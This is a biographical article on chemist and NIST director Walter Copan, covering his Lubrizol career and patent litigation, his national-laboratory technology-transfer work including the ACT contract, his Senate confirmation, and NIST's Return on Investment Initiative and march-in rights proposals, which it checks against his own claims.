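# Walter Copan: chemist, technology-transfer executive and director of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology

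## Chemistry at Case Western Reserve and 28 years at Lubrizol, 1971–2003

Walter G. Copan (born 1954) is an American physical chemist who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from October 2017 to January 2021. Before that, he worked for 28 years at Lubrizol, an Ohio company that makes chemicals for engine oil, and then licensed inventions for two US national laboratories. After leaving NIST, he ran research and technology transfer at Colorado School of Mines, a public university.

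NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department. It maintains the country's reference measurements, studies how to measure things better and helps industry develop technical standards, but it does not regulate. A technical standard is an agreed specification, test method or vocabulary that lets buyers compare products and lets products work together. In the United States, industry bodies write most standards, and companies mostly adopt them by choice. The grades on a bottle of motor oil, for example, come from the American Petroleum Institute.

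Technology transfer means moving an invention from the laboratory that made it to a company that can develop and sell it, usually through a licence, joint research or a new firm. Two 1980 laws set the terms for research funded by the US government. The Bayh-Dole Act lets universities, small firms and other contractors own what they invent with federal money, on conditions that include a free licence for the government's own use. The Stevenson-Wydler Act made technology transfer part of the federal laboratories' job. Congress amended it in 1986 to allow the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with an outside partner. Under a CRADA, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, and can promise the partner a licence to the results.

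### Two degrees and a dissertation on light-sensitive proteins

Copan grew up in Cleveland, Ohio, where he earned a dual degree in chemistry and music from Case Western Reserve University in 1975. He joined Lubrizol as a research chemist the same year. In 1976 he founded a company choir, the Lubrizol Chorale, which he directed until 1988. He took academic leave in 1978 to return to Case Western Reserve for a PhD in physical chemistry, which he completed in 1982. These details come from the questionnaire and résumé he gave the Senate as a nominee in 2017, which the Senate Commerce Committee printed in *Nominations to the Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2019). The official biography on NIST's *Walter G. Copan* page lists the same degrees and years.

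His dissertation, "Carbon-13 and Nitrogen-15 NMR Studies of Rhodopsin and Bacteriorhodopsin", concerned two proteins that respond to light. Rhodopsin, found in the rod cells of the eye, makes vision in dim light possible. It contains retinal, a small bent molecule that the body makes from vitamin A. Light straightens the retinal, which changes the protein's shape and starts a chain of reactions that produces a nerve signal. Bacteriorhodopsin, found in a microbe that lives in very salty water, also contains retinal, but it uses the energy of light to pump protons out of the cell. The microbe draws power from the resulting imbalance. Chemists study the two proteins together because retinal attaches to both in the same way, through a carbon-nitrogen bond.

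Chemists can examine such a bond with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). They put a sample in a strong magnet and measure the radio frequencies that its atomic nuclei absorb. The electrons around each nucleus shift its frequency slightly, so the signal gives information about the atom's chemical surroundings. Ordinary carbon gives no signal, and ordinary nitrogen gives a poor one. The usable isotopes, carbon-13 and nitrogen-15, make up only about 1% and 0.4% of the natural elements, so researchers often build more of them into the molecule at the spot they want to see. With these labels at the carbon–nitrogen bond, NMR can help show whether the nitrogen carries an additional proton, which chemists still disagreed about for rhodopsin in the 1970s. The question matters because the proton affects which colours the protein absorbs, and in bacteriorhodopsin it is part of the pump.

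Copan claimed much more for the work in his *Statement of Walter G. Copan* (2017), prepared for his confirmation hearing, where he told senators that the research "would establish the fundamental biochemical understanding of human vision". That is hard to reconcile with the history of the field, because biochemists had known the fundamentals for two decades when he began the research. George Wald of Harvard had found vitamin A in the retina in the 1930s, and by the end of the 1950s his group had shown that light acts by straightening the molecule retinal. Wald shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1967, eleven years before Copan began his doctorate. Finer chemical questions remained open, including the state of the bond between retinal and protein, and a dissertation on isotope signals could help answer them.

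Copan carried out the project with Case Western Reserve's medical school and the University of Guelph in Canada. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he finished before anyone else in his graduate class, and partly credited his years in industry.

### Engine oil and the climb into management

Lubrizol, the company he returned to, had begun in 1928 with a suspension of graphite in oil that stopped car springs from creaking. In 1942 it stopped making finished oils and made only additives, according to David Salamie's company history, *The Lubrizol Corporation*. It sold mainly to oil companies, and its only competitors were also oil companies. When a firm such as Exxon needed an additive it did not make, it preferred to buy from Lubrizol rather than from a rival oil producer.

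Much of a modern engine oil's performance comes from additives. Detergents and dispersants keep the engine clean. Dispersants hold dirt in suspension so that it does not bake onto the pistons as varnish or settle as sludge. Other additives slow oxidation and wear, and viscosity modifiers keep the oil from thinning too much when hot. Additive makers sell these substances, often as ready-made packages, to oil companies, which blend them into their base oils.

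Copan listed the following posts for the Senate committee.

| Years | Position at Lubrizol |
|---|---|
| 1975–1977 | Research chemist, physics and analytical chemistry |
| 1977–1978 | Research chemist, competitive intelligence |
| 1978–1982 | Academic leave for the PhD |
| 1982–1983 | Research chemist, polymer characterisation and physical chemistry |
| 1983–1985 | Group leader, analytical research and competitive intelligence |
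| 1985–1987 | Group leader, molecular spectroscopy |
| 1987–1989 | Business unit manager, polymers and viscosity modifiers; technology manager, engine lubricants |
| 1989–1993 | Manager, petroleum chemicals technology, Derbyshire, UK |
| 1993–1998 | Department head, application technology and physical and analytical sciences |
| 1998–1999 | Director, technology strategy; commercial manager, Europe |
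| 1999–2003 | Managing director, technology transfer and licensing |

His 28 years at Lubrizol therefore include four on leave. He describes every job he held from 1983 onwards as a management job, so he worked as a full-time industrial chemist for only about three years before his doctorate and one after it.

In Derbyshire he set up a department of 35 people that developed products and gave technical help to customers in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the former Soviet Union. He also led a European chemical industry task force on the environmental effects of transport. Back in Ohio from 1993, he ran two research departments with more than 120 staff between them. In his 1998 post he oversaw a technology portfolio that he valued at over $400 million. He was also responsible for building a fuel business in Europe and absorbing Adibis, the additives business that Lubrizol had just bought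 from BP.

### Lubrizol v. Exxon

Lubrizol's largest legal fight of those years began, by Copan's account, in the competitive intelligence group he led, whose work included finding out what rivals put in their products. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that the group discovered Exxon's alleged infringement of a core Lubrizol patent, US Patent 4,234,435, and that he supplied documents and deposition statements for the case. The dates fit, since he took over the group in 1983 and Lubrizol sued on 30 March 1984. The main American ruling covers the chemistry and the law but does not mention Copan or explain how Lubrizol came to suspect Exxon, so his own testimony is the only evidence for his part in the discovery.

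The patent dates from November 1980. Its inventors were Norman Meinhardt and Kirk Davis, who assigned it to Lubrizol. It covers oils and concentrates containing a dispersant that also improves viscosity, so that one ingredient does some of the work of two. To make it, chemists start with polyisobutylene, a long hydrocarbon chain, and react it with maleic anhydride, which attaches small clusters of atoms known as succinic groups to the chains. They then react the product with an amine. The patent sets three numerical conditions:

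- The starting chains have a number average molecular weight of 1,300 to about 5,000.
- The ratio of weight average to number average molecular weight, a measure of how much the chains vary in length, lies between about 1.5 and 4.
- The product has an average of at least 1.3 succinic groups for each chain that forms part of it.

Exxon accepted that its product, ECA 10444, met the conditions on molecular weight. The companies disagreed about how to count chains for the last condition, the ratio of succinic groups to polyisobutylene chains. Some polyisobutylene never reacts and stays in the mixture. Exxon counted these unreacted chains and got a ratio of 1.13, outside the patent's range, while Lubrizol excluded them and got 1.43, within it. For every 100 chains that go in, there are 113 succinic groups, but only about 79 chains carry any, and 113 divided by 79 is 1.43.

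In June 1988 Judge Alice Batchelder of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio sided with Lubrizol in *Lubrizol Corp. v. Exxon Corp.* In ordinary chemical usage, a substituent is a group that has replaced another in a molecule, so an unreacted chain is not a substituent. Exxon pointed to a worked example in the patent, in which the residue of the reaction "is" the desired agent, and argued that the agent must therefore include everything in the residue. It conceded that its reading would fail if the word had been "contains". The judge found that one verb in an example could not change the definition in the claims, the numbered sentences that set out what a patent covers. Exxon also argued that the patent was invalid because earlier patents and products, several of them Lubrizol's own, had anticipated the invention or made it obvious, but the evidence so far did not persuade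 her.

Her order was a preliminary injunction, which stops a defendant from selling a product until the court decides the case. To get one, Lubrizol had to show that it was likely to win at trial, that it would otherwise suffer harm money could not repair, that this harm outweighed the harm to Exxon, and that an injunction served the public interest. Much of the urgency came from a new technical standard. In March 1988 the American Petroleum Institute had announced SG, a grade of passenger-car oil that all cars of the 1990 model year would need. Oil companies rarely change additive suppliers, because a change can mean cleaning tanks and installing new meters, but a new grade forces them to reformulate anyway, so they shop around. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found that customers Lubrizol lost in those few months would probably not return for years, while Exxon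 already had a non-infringing product that met the new grade.

Exxon settled the case in October 1988, shortly before trial, agreeing to pay $80 million and to stop selling more than 300 products, Salamie writes. Lubrizol's net income rose from $81.3 million in 1987 to $131.2 million in 1988, largely because of the settlement.

Meanwhile, Exxon sued Lubrizol over a patent Exxon held on using a small amount of copper as an antioxidant in motor oil. Exxon won at trial in 1992, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Exxon Wins Suit on Oil Additive*. Lubrizol replied that it used little of the additive and could easily replace it. In 1995 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed the finding of wilful infringement, as Cone, Galvan and Bacon (1996) recount in *Recent Developments in Patent Law*. When Exxon asked for a rehearing, judges explained that it had proved that Lubrizol's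 product contained the right chemicals, but not that it contained them in the required amounts. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that the decision made important new law on how inventors may claim chemical mixtures. As in the Ohio case, a great deal of money depended on how a mixture's ingredients were measured. Exxon then sought a new trial, and its request was before the Federal Circuit in 1998.

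Lubrizol's clearest courtroom victory came in Canada, against Exxon's affiliate Imperial Oil. After a full trial, the judge held in 1990 that the Canadian patent was valid and that Imperial had infringed it, and ordered an accounting of Imperial's profits, according to the summary in the Federal Court of Canada's *Lubrizol Corp. et al. v. Imperial Oil Ltd* (1994). Imperial lost its appeal on those points. Lubrizol then won exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, because Imperial had knowingly breached an injunction. The Federal Court of Appeal set that award aside in *Lubrizol Corp. v. Imperial Oil Ltd* (1996), holding that a court must settle ordinary damages before deciding whether further punishment is necessary, and that Imperial deserved a chance to explain its conduct.

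On 31 March 1999, Lubrizol and Exxon settled all their litigation except that in Canada. Under the terms they jointly announced, Lubrizol received $16.8 million, each company gained rights under some of the other's patents, and neither admitted liability (Lubrizol and Exxon, 1999).

In his résumé, Copan wrote that he led preparations for "successful global patent infringement litigation". "Successful" is fair, since Lubrizol obtained an injunction and $80 million in the United States and a judgment after trial in Canada. But his questionnaire answer, that the case "ultimately settled" after extensive litigation, is more exact. The American result was a settlement based on a preliminary ruling, and it set off or coincided with another decade of suits by both sides.

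### Head of licensing, 1999–2003

Copan took charge of technology transfer and licensing in the year of that last settlement. Demand for additives had weakened, and in late 1998 Lubrizol had announced that it would cut 12% of its workforce over three years. Licensing offered income from inventions that the company had already paid to develop. The new unit also handled patents, investments in young firms and outside research ties, and Copan named Caterpillar, BASF, BP and Chevron among its partners. In 2002 Lubrizol also gave patents valued at about $22.4 million to a manufacturing programme in Cleveland, according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History.

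It is uncertain how much the unit earned, because Copan gave the Senate Commerce Committee two versions of the same figure. At the top of his résumé, he credited the licensing business with "over $150M/year profits". A page later, he described transactions and licences with "contribution income over $150M", without saying that this was annual. Contribution income normally means what remains after direct costs but before overheads and tax. Lubrizol's entire net income in 1995 was $176 million, on sales of $1.6 billion. The comparison is inconclusive because the year and the measure differ, but a total of $150 million over several years is much more plausible than a new licensing unit earning that much every year, which would have been extraordinary.

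On his résumé, Copan listed the founding of Lubrizol's paints, coatings and inks unit under 1999–2003, but his own list of awards dates the launch work to 1987 and 1988. He also listed related deals under 1999–2003, including one with Noveon, a maker of speciality chemicals. Lubrizol bought Noveon in June 2004, after he had left, so at most he worked on earlier dealings with the firm.

From 1998 to 2003 he also sat on the national advisory council of the Federal Laboratory Consortium, the network of US government laboratories for technology transfer. He moved to one of those laboratories in 2003.

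## From national laboratories to Senate confirmation, 2003–2017

Copan left Lubrizol after a conversation with Richard Truly, a retired admiral and former astronaut who directed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in Golden, Colorado. Copan had advised the Department of Energy for years, and Truly asked whether he had ever considered improving the federal laboratories from within. Copan told the Senate Commerce Committee that the conversation was "a turning point for me". He joined NREL in June 2003 as principal licensing executive, a post that he says the laboratory created to get more of its inventions into use.

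### Licences at NREL and exhaust fumes at Clean Diesel

The government owns NREL, but a contractor runs it and can own the patents on its scientists' inventions. A licensing executive finds companies that might develop those inventions and negotiates the terms. A licence can be exclusive or open to several firms, and it can cover a single use, so a laboratory might license the same enzyme to an ethanol producer and a detergent maker. The company usually pays fees or a share of its sales. It may also have to meet development deadlines, which stop it from acquiring an invention and leaving it unused.

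Copan listed licences in solar and wind power, energy storage, vehicle fuels, building systems and biorefineries, which make fuels and chemicals from plant matter. According to his official NIST biography, he also made organisational changes that led to "more productive commercialization". Neither his résumé nor the biography gives the number of licences he signed or the income from them.

After two years he went back to business, as executive vice president and chief technology officer of Clean Diesel Technologies in Bridgeport, Connecticut. The company developed and licensed ways to cut pollution from diesel engines. One was a fuel additive containing a little platinum, which helps soot caught in an exhaust filter burn off at a lower temperature. Another was a system that injected urea into the exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxides over a catalyst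 to form nitrogen and water.

Copan says he led Clean Diesel's listing on the NASDAQ in October 2007. The listing moved the company to a more prominent exchange, but its shares already traded over the counter in the United States and on a junior market in London. John Thune, the committee's chairman, therefore overstated the change when he said at Copan's confirmation hearing that Copan had helped the company "go public".

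In his résumé, the only source for the claim, Copan also calls himself a "key contributor" to a fifteenfold rise in revenue over four years. He does not give the years or the sums. The starting point matters for a company of this size, since growth from $200,000 to $3 million would fit the description.

He is more careful about the company's 2010 merger with Catalytic Solutions, a maker of emission-control catalysts, saying that he "established framework" for it. The deal closed that October, about six months after he started his next job, at Brookhaven. His financial disclosures to the Senate Commerce Committee date his retirement plan there from April 2010.

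### A new contract for the national laboratories

Copan was managing director for technology commercialization and partnerships at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, which works on nuclear physics, particle accelerators, energy and materials. In that role he helped create the Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), a contract under which companies pay for research at a national laboratory.

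In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, named the laboratories' lack of flexibility over contract terms as a main barrier to technology transfer. Companies that answered a Department of Energy inquiry objected that existing contracts required them to pay in advance and to indemnify the laboratory (cover its losses if the work led to legal claims). *Department of Energy Agreements for Commercializing Technology* (Howieson, Sergi and Shipp, 2013) traces the new contract to these complaints and compares its terms with those of the existing joint-research contract, the CRADA.

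The main change is that under ACT, the contractor that runs the laboratory signs the contract with the company as a private business, whereas the laboratory itself signs a CRADA. The Department of Energy must approve each CRADA but does not approve ACT contracts. Instead, it has ten days to review a description of the work, check for conflicts of interest and make sure that the laboratory can spare the staff and equipment. Work can begin after a preliminary approval, which takes up to three days.

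Because the contractor signs as a private party, it can take on risks that the government will not. A company that signs a CRADA indemnifies both the government and the contractor, and gets no guarantee of a result. Under ACT, the contractor indemnifies the government and negotiates with the company over how much of the risk to pass on. The contractor can also promise a deadline, a result or a fixed price. If the laboratory misses its target, the contractor pays, and it may charge a fee on top of the cost of the work for carrying that risk.

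The payment terms follow the same logic. The department will not let a laboratory work for a company on credit, so a CRADA partner normally pays 60 days ahead. With ACT, the contractor can pay the advance itself and charge the company for doing so. This matters most to small firms, although Howieson and colleagues heard that large ones disliked the advance too.

Patents are the most complicated part. Under a CRADA, each side owns what its own people invent, they share joint inventions, and the company has an option to license the laboratory's share. ACT lets the contractor and the company decide beforehand which of them will have first claim to an invention, and they can divide the rights by use. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State had already divided rights this way under an older arrangement, when it licensed a scanning technology to a security firm and a clothes-fitting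 business for different uses. Neither firm wanted the other's market, and a conventional contract would have given one of them the whole invention.

The government can also give up some rights to inventions under ACT. Under a CRADA, it always keeps a free licence to use them. Howieson and colleagues say in one place that it keeps the same licence under ACT, and in another that its rights are negotiable. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about ACT* supports the second description: for many types of technology, the government can choose a narrower licence that covers only research.

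During the trial period, companies could not pay for ACT work with federal money, which excluded many small firms that depend on federal research grants. Some laboratory managers wanted to lift the ban, while others doubted that taxpayers should fund a contractor's fee for bearing risk.

### Copan's part in ACT

Copan told the Senate Commerce Committee that he chaired the task force that set up ACT, on behalf of the council of national laboratory directors, and that he "designed, negotiated and implemented" it. He called it the department's first new technology-transfer mechanism in over 25 years, a figure that fits if one counts from 1986, when Congress created the CRADA.

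The idea behind ACT was older. Since 1965 the research institute Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest, had held a permit to sell the laboratory's services privately and at its own risk. Battelle and the department had agreed to end the permit by 2012, so Battelle needed a replacement. Howieson and colleagues, who interviewed 24 laboratory and government staff, including Copan, write that department officials and the laboratories' technology-transfer managers designed ACT together, drawing on the permit. Battelle gave Copan a leadership award in 2012 for his work on ACT. The award supports his claim to a leading role, but Battelle was not a neutral judge, because it gained from the new contract and was a parent of the company that ran Brookhaven. It is fair to credit Copan with leading the negotiations, but not with inventing the model.

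### Slow take-up and a critical audit

The Energy Secretary approved the terms in October 2011, and eight laboratories, including Brookhaven, joined a three-year trial in February 2012. Several others did not join. Universities that ran laboratories often lacked the cash to cover advances and indemnities, and basic-science laboratories had few commercial clients to offer guarantees to.

The Department of Energy's *Report on Technology Transfer and Related Technology Partnering Activities* (2016) and *Report on Technology Transfer Activities* (2018) give the following numbers of agreements.

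| Fiscal year | ACT agreements | CRADAs |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 | 742 |
| 2013 | 54 | 742 |
| 2014 | 67 | 702 |
| 2015 | 74 | 734 |

ACT looks larger when measured in money. In fiscal 2014, outside sponsors paid $29.0 million for ACT work and $64.3 million for CRADAs. But about half of all ACT funding in the first three years came from one agreement on advanced lasers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The department's auditors valued that agreement at $46 million.

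Brookhaven itself was slow to use the contract. According to Howieson and colleagues, it had at least five potential ACT deals in February 2013, but the Department of Energy recorded none there in fiscal 2012 or 2013. Almost all the ACT deals the department recorded in those years were at Pacific Northwest.

That concentration troubled the auditors. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the Pilot Program* (2015) examined all 73 agreements the department had approved by May 2014. Pacific Northwest held 68, together worth about $9.4 million, and half of those were for laboratory and analytical services with little prospect of a new product. Twenty-two were for calibrating dosimeters, which measure radiation exposure. Ten were for environmental analysis, such as the effects of hydroelectric dams on habitat. In the other two, Battelle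 hired its own laboratory to study mercury in seawater and carbon dioxide storage in China.

The auditors also found that Pacific Northwest had accepted a battery company's claim to be American-owned, although the laboratory's files indicated a foreign parent. One agreement used federal money despite the ban, and three more may have done so. Of the 33 clients the laboratory reported as new, 12 had worked with it before. The department had set no performance goals for the trial, and no permanent official was in charge for much of it. Even so, the auditors found no specific harm to the department and accepted that ACT had given companies more access to the laboratories.

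Department managers replied that the purpose had always been access, and that the auditors were reading too much into the word "commercializing". They had a reasonable case, since a power company that needs its dosimeters calibrated is a legitimate customer, and Pacific Northwest managers said that no private firm offered the service. But Copan and others had promoted ACT as a way to move technology to market, which calibration does not do. The department later settled the question in its favour. Its standard contract clause, *Agreements for commercializing technology* (2024), states that laboratories can also use ACT for technical assistance, training and studies.

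The numbers were low elsewhere because most contractors had never acted as private businesses inside a government laboratory and were reluctant to bear the financial risk. Battelle, by contrast, had done so for decades. The department extended the trial, then made ACT permanent on 31 October 2017 and began a separate trial that allowed federal funding.

### Start-ups on Long Island and ventures in Colorado

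Copan was also a founding partner of Accelerate Long Island, an alliance to start and finance local companies. He states in his résumé that more start-ups came out of Brookhaven between 2010 and 2013 than from its founding in 1947 until then, but he gives no numbers. If the earlier total was two or three, which is possible for a laboratory devoted mainly to basic physics, a handful of new firms would make the claim true.

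NIST also credits him with starting a scheme for which there is better evidence of results. The scheme invited applicants for the Department of Energy's small-business research grants to build on inventions from national laboratories and universities. The department offered 18 such inventions in fiscal 2013 and made two awards. A year later it offered 33 and made seven.

Copan returned to Colorado in 2013 as president of TAEUS, an engineering and patent consultancy that he says he turned around. He later went to arbitration to recover unpaid compensation and settled in April 2016. He then co-founded the patent advisory firm IP Engineering Group, the building-materials company Impact Engineered Wood and a non-profit, Rocky Mountain Innovation Partners, which handled technology transfer for the US Air Force Academy and others. He also advised Tekcapital, a British firm that finds commercial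 uses for university inventions.

### The nomination

NIST had been without a permanent director since Willie May stepped down on 4 January 2017. In an interview published as *NIST Director Nominee Discusses His Vision for the Agency* (Ambrose, 2017), Copan said talks with him had begun in late 2016. President Trump announced the nomination on 12 September 2017 and sent it to the Senate two days later. Copan said he carried no "political stripes", and he reported no political contributions of $500 or more in the previous ten years. Asked on his questionnaire for anything else the senators should know, he wrote that a former NIST director, whom he did not name, had called him probably the best candidate ever nominated for the job.

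The hearing on 27 September covered four nominees for four agencies, and senators of both parties praised Copan. Ambrose (2017) reported in *NIST Director and NOAA Deputy Administrator Nominees* that Copan faced few questions in person. Most of what he told the Senate is therefore in writing.

On his questionnaire he named three challenges for NIST. The first was to preserve its essential scientific abilities on a limited budget. The second was to bring its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risk of computer attacks, into wider use, especially among small businesses, because the guide and its related standards suited large organisations with more money and staff. The third was to keep up with industry's demand for new kinds of measurement in fields such as communications, bioscience and computing. To help meet that demand, he wanted NIST to have more kinds of contract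 and partnership, much as ACT had given the energy laboratories another option.

Senator Bill Nelson asked Copan to protect NIST's scientists from political interference, pointing out that the administration wanted to cut the agency's work on measuring greenhouse gases by 40%. Copan agreed without qualification and cited a Commerce Department policy that lets scientists speak freely to the press about their official work. He was vaguer when Nelson asked whether research on disaster resilience should take climate models into account. He replied that NIST's approach allowed it to use such tools and that he looked forward to a briefing.

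He took a clearer position on audits. A House bill would have required NIST to check whether federal agencies complied with cybersecurity requirements, on the grounds that the Department of Homeland Security had failed to do so. Copan told Senator Gary Peters that auditing lay outside NIST's charter and would give it a regulatory function that "may undermine NIST's role and independence". He did not explain how, but his reasoning was probably that companies and agencies help NIST write its guidance partly because it cannot punish them. If NIST also inspected them, they would have reason to hide their weaknesses and lobby for standards they already met. Copan did not say who should do the checking instead, but offered to help Congress look for alternatives.

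### Praise for MEP and a plan to stop paying for it

In his interview with Ambrose, Copan praised a recent analysis of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), a NIST programme that gives technical help to small and medium-sized manufacturers through centres across the country. The analysis compared federal spending on MEP with the income tax that the government collected as a result. Copan said the return was "over eight to one" and that he liked measurements of that kind. He raised no doubts about the ratio, although it depends on how much of a firm's hiring one attributes to the advice it received.

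President Trump, who had just nominated Copan, wanted to end MEP. His budget proposal for fiscal 2018 included $6 million to wind it down. The proposal would also have cut NIST's core research by 13% and its industrial technology services, the budget line that includes MEP, by 86%. But Congress had raised the federal share of established MEP centres' costs to 50% earlier in 2017, and both chambers' spending bills would have cut NIST by less than Trump proposed.

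When Peters asked whether he would commit to growing MEP, Copan wrote that it played "a critical role" and that he would "implement the planned transition to non-federal funding". He gave Senators Tammy Duckworth and Catherine Cortez Masto nearly the same answer. He did not answer Duckworth's questions about what state officials said about replacing the federal money and which services would be cut if the states did not replace it.

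Nominees rarely contradict the president's budget, which probably explains Copan's wording, but his position is still hard to defend. If each federal dollar really brought back eight in tax, ending the funding would cost the Treasury money unless states and manufacturers replaced nearly all of it, and Copan gave no evidence that they would.

The Senate confirmed Copan on 5 October 2017 without a roll call. No senator recorded an objection, but there is no tally of votes in his favour. He took office on 16 October.

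## Directing NIST, 2017–2021

As NIST director, Copan could rewrite some of the rules he had worked under during 14 years of licensing inventions, because the Commerce Secretary has delegated to the director the power to issue regulations under the Bayh-Dole Act. In January 2018, three months into the job, he told senators that he would expand a review of federal technology transfer and look for "unintended barriers" between the laboratory and the market. He called the subject "a passion that I bring to NIST", according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *One Year Later* (2019).

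### The Return on Investment Initiative

The review became the Return on Investment (ROI) Initiative, which NIST launched with the White House science office on 19 April 2018. The US government spends over $150 billion a year on research, about a third of it in more than 300 federal laboratories and the rest at universities and companies. The initiative's premise was that too many of the inventions from this research never leave the laboratory.

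*Return on Investment Initiative for Unleashing American Innovation* (2019), the final report of NIST's initiative, uses "return" to mean benefits of every kind, including national security. NIST did not calculate a return. The report's summary credits technology transfer with "over $1 trillion in economic growth" between 1996 and 2015, but this looks like a misreading. The main text gives an estimate by the university licensing managers' association that academic licensing added as much as $591 billion to gross domestic product in those years. The association's larger figure, up to $1.3 trillion, appears to be gross output, which counts a component again each time a firm sells it as part of another product.

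On 1 May 2018 NIST published a request for information, a formal call for public comment that ran until 30 July. It also held public meetings in San Jose, Denver, the Chicago area and its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Copan had a good idea of the answers well before the comment period closed. *Unleashing American Innovation* (Copan 2018), his slides for an association of research universities on 7 June, listed ten "systemic challenges". They included march-in rights, the government's free licence, software copyright and conflict-of-interest rules, all of which ended up in the report. Three of the four meetings had taken place by then, so he may have taken these points from them. But he was also a technology-transfer manager himself, and people in that profession had made many of these complaints for years.

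NIST released a draft with 15 proposed actions on 6 December 2018. Copan wrote in a covering letter (NIST, 2018) that carrying them out "will increase the impact" of federal research spending. A government shutdown then took the draft offline. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that campaigns for cheaper medicines, recorded in *The December 2018 NIST Draft Green paper on "Return on Investment"* that it had asked for more time to comment. NIST moved the comment deadline from 9 January to 5 February 2019.

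The final version came out in April 2019 as a green paper, a discussion document that does not commit the government to any action. The 15 actions had become 15 "findings", most of them introduced with "according to stakeholders". NIST explained in a footnote that stakeholders included commenters, other agencies and earlier reports, and that the word did not imply consensus. It also warned that other agencies had not formally cleared the text. These changes make it hard to tell which findings were NIST's own opinion. Copan signed the preface, in which he described the long-term goal as removing barriers to innovation. NIST staff prepared the analysis with help from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research group.

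NIST's advisory board of executives and academics commended the work in February 2019, although one of its subcommittees had helped to revise the draft.

### Software, start-ups and the government's licence

Work by federal employees has no copyright in the United States, so anyone may copy a program that NIST's scientists write. NIST's *ROI Green Paper FAQs* explain that universities and the contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories can copyright their software even when the government pays for it. Brookhaven, where Copan had worked, could therefore offer a company exclusive rights to a program, but NIST could not.

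The difference complicates joint work. The University of Colorado Boulder told NIST that when a university and a federal laboratory write a program together, the university can license its copyright but the laboratory cannot take part in the deal. Supporters of a change also argued that companies will not pay to turn research code into a product if rivals can copy the original. In response to the draft, opponents said federal code should stay free. NIST conceded that free reuse is also the main aim of open-source licences, but concluded that the lack of copyright held back commercial use. One audit it relied on for companies' attitudes dated from 1990, before open-source code became a normal part of commercial software, although interviews with government researchers published in 2013 supported the same conclusion.

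Another finding concerned scientists who want to start or advise companies. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part in official matters in which they have a financial interest. An inventor who receives patent royalties from a company has such an interest in it. A start-up can therefore license a device from a federal laboratory and find that the inventor is not allowed to help make it work. The rules still apply during unpaid leave.

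Universities usually manage such conflicts instead of forbidding them, and some contractor-run laboratories do the same. Sandia National Laboratories let staff leave to build a company and guaranteed them a job if they returned within two years. By 2008, participants had started 44 companies and expanded another 46. NIST found that federal scientists lacked this freedom and discussed leave of up to three years. Sandia's figures do not show how many of the companies would have existed anyway. NIST also wrote much more about the drawbacks of the rules than about the abuses they prevent, such as a scientist steering public research towards a firm he partly owns.

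NIST reported confusion about the government's free licence to federally funded inventions and also took a position on its scope. The licence also covers contractors that an agency hires to manufacture an invention. NIST wrote that it "should not extend" to goods that others sell unless the government or its contractor directly uses, provides or consumes them. On that reading, the Department of Veterans Affairs could probably commission a cheap copy of a federally funded drug for its own hospitals, but Medicare probably could not, because it pays for medicines that patients collect from private pharmacies. Lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, called the narrow reading "a positive development".

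### March-in rights and drug prices

A university that owns a promising drug patent often gives one company an exclusive licence. If federal money paid for the research, the agency that provided it can break that exclusivity by using its march-in rights. It can order the owner or the licensee to license another responsible applicant, and if they refuse, it can grant the licence itself. The Bayh-Dole Act allows this on four grounds:

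- The owner or licensee is not taking effective steps to bring the invention to "practical application" within a reasonable time.
- They are not reasonably satisfying health or safety needs.
- They are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- They have broken the rule that an exclusive licensee must manufacture substantially in the United States.

Marching in allows competition but does not set a price. A competitor may charge less, but must first win approval to sell the drug and may need rights to other patents on it. When NIST published the green paper, no agency had ever used the power. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, had received 12 requests, ten of them about high prices, and had refused them all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, NIH holds that price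 alone does not justify marching in if patients can get the product.

The dispute is over the meaning of "terms". Under the Act, an invention reaches practical application only when its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". If "terms" includes the price, a drug sold in every pharmacy can still fail the test because it costs too much, and the agency can march in. If the word refers only to the terms on which the owner licenses manufacturers, a drug on the market passes at almost any price.

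Campaigners for cheaper drugs take the first view. The wording supports this view, since the public buys medicines rather than negotiating patent licences. The campaigners also argue that taxpayers who paid for the research should be able to afford the resulting drugs. When NIST later proposed to limit the use of price, KEI (2021) called the proposal an attempt to "eliminate the obligation" to offer products on reasonable terms.

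Universities and investors reply that allowing march-in over high prices would lead to fewer new drugs. A university discovery needs years of expensive trials and often fails. Companies accept that risk in return for exclusivity, and they may not if the government can take away that exclusivity once the drug succeeds. Commenters told NIST that the threat of march-in had already stopped some deals. Opponents of march-in over price could also cite Birch Bayh and Robert Dole, the senators the Act is named after, who wrote in 2002 that it "makes no reference to a reasonable price".

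Both arguments have weaknesses. The senators wrote their letter 22 years after Congress passed the Act, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant. Lost deals are hard to count, because nobody records the licences that companies turn down. On the other side, campaigners who rely on the plain wording still have to decide what price is reasonable for a drug whose maker also paid for many failures. NIST reported both views but leaned towards the universities, suggesting that regulations could make clear that agencies would not use march-in rights for "price control".

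### The 2021 proposal and the 2023 rule

NIST published that idea as a draft regulation on 4 January 2021, 16 days before Copan left office. *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2021) presented the regulation as a way to carry out the ROI Initiative. The draft would bar agencies from marching in "exclusively" because of a company's pricing decisions. In *Proposed Changes to March-In and Other Bayh-Dole Regulations for Federally Funded Inventions* (2021), the law firm Arnold & Porter read this as a rejection of calls to use march-in rights against drug prices.

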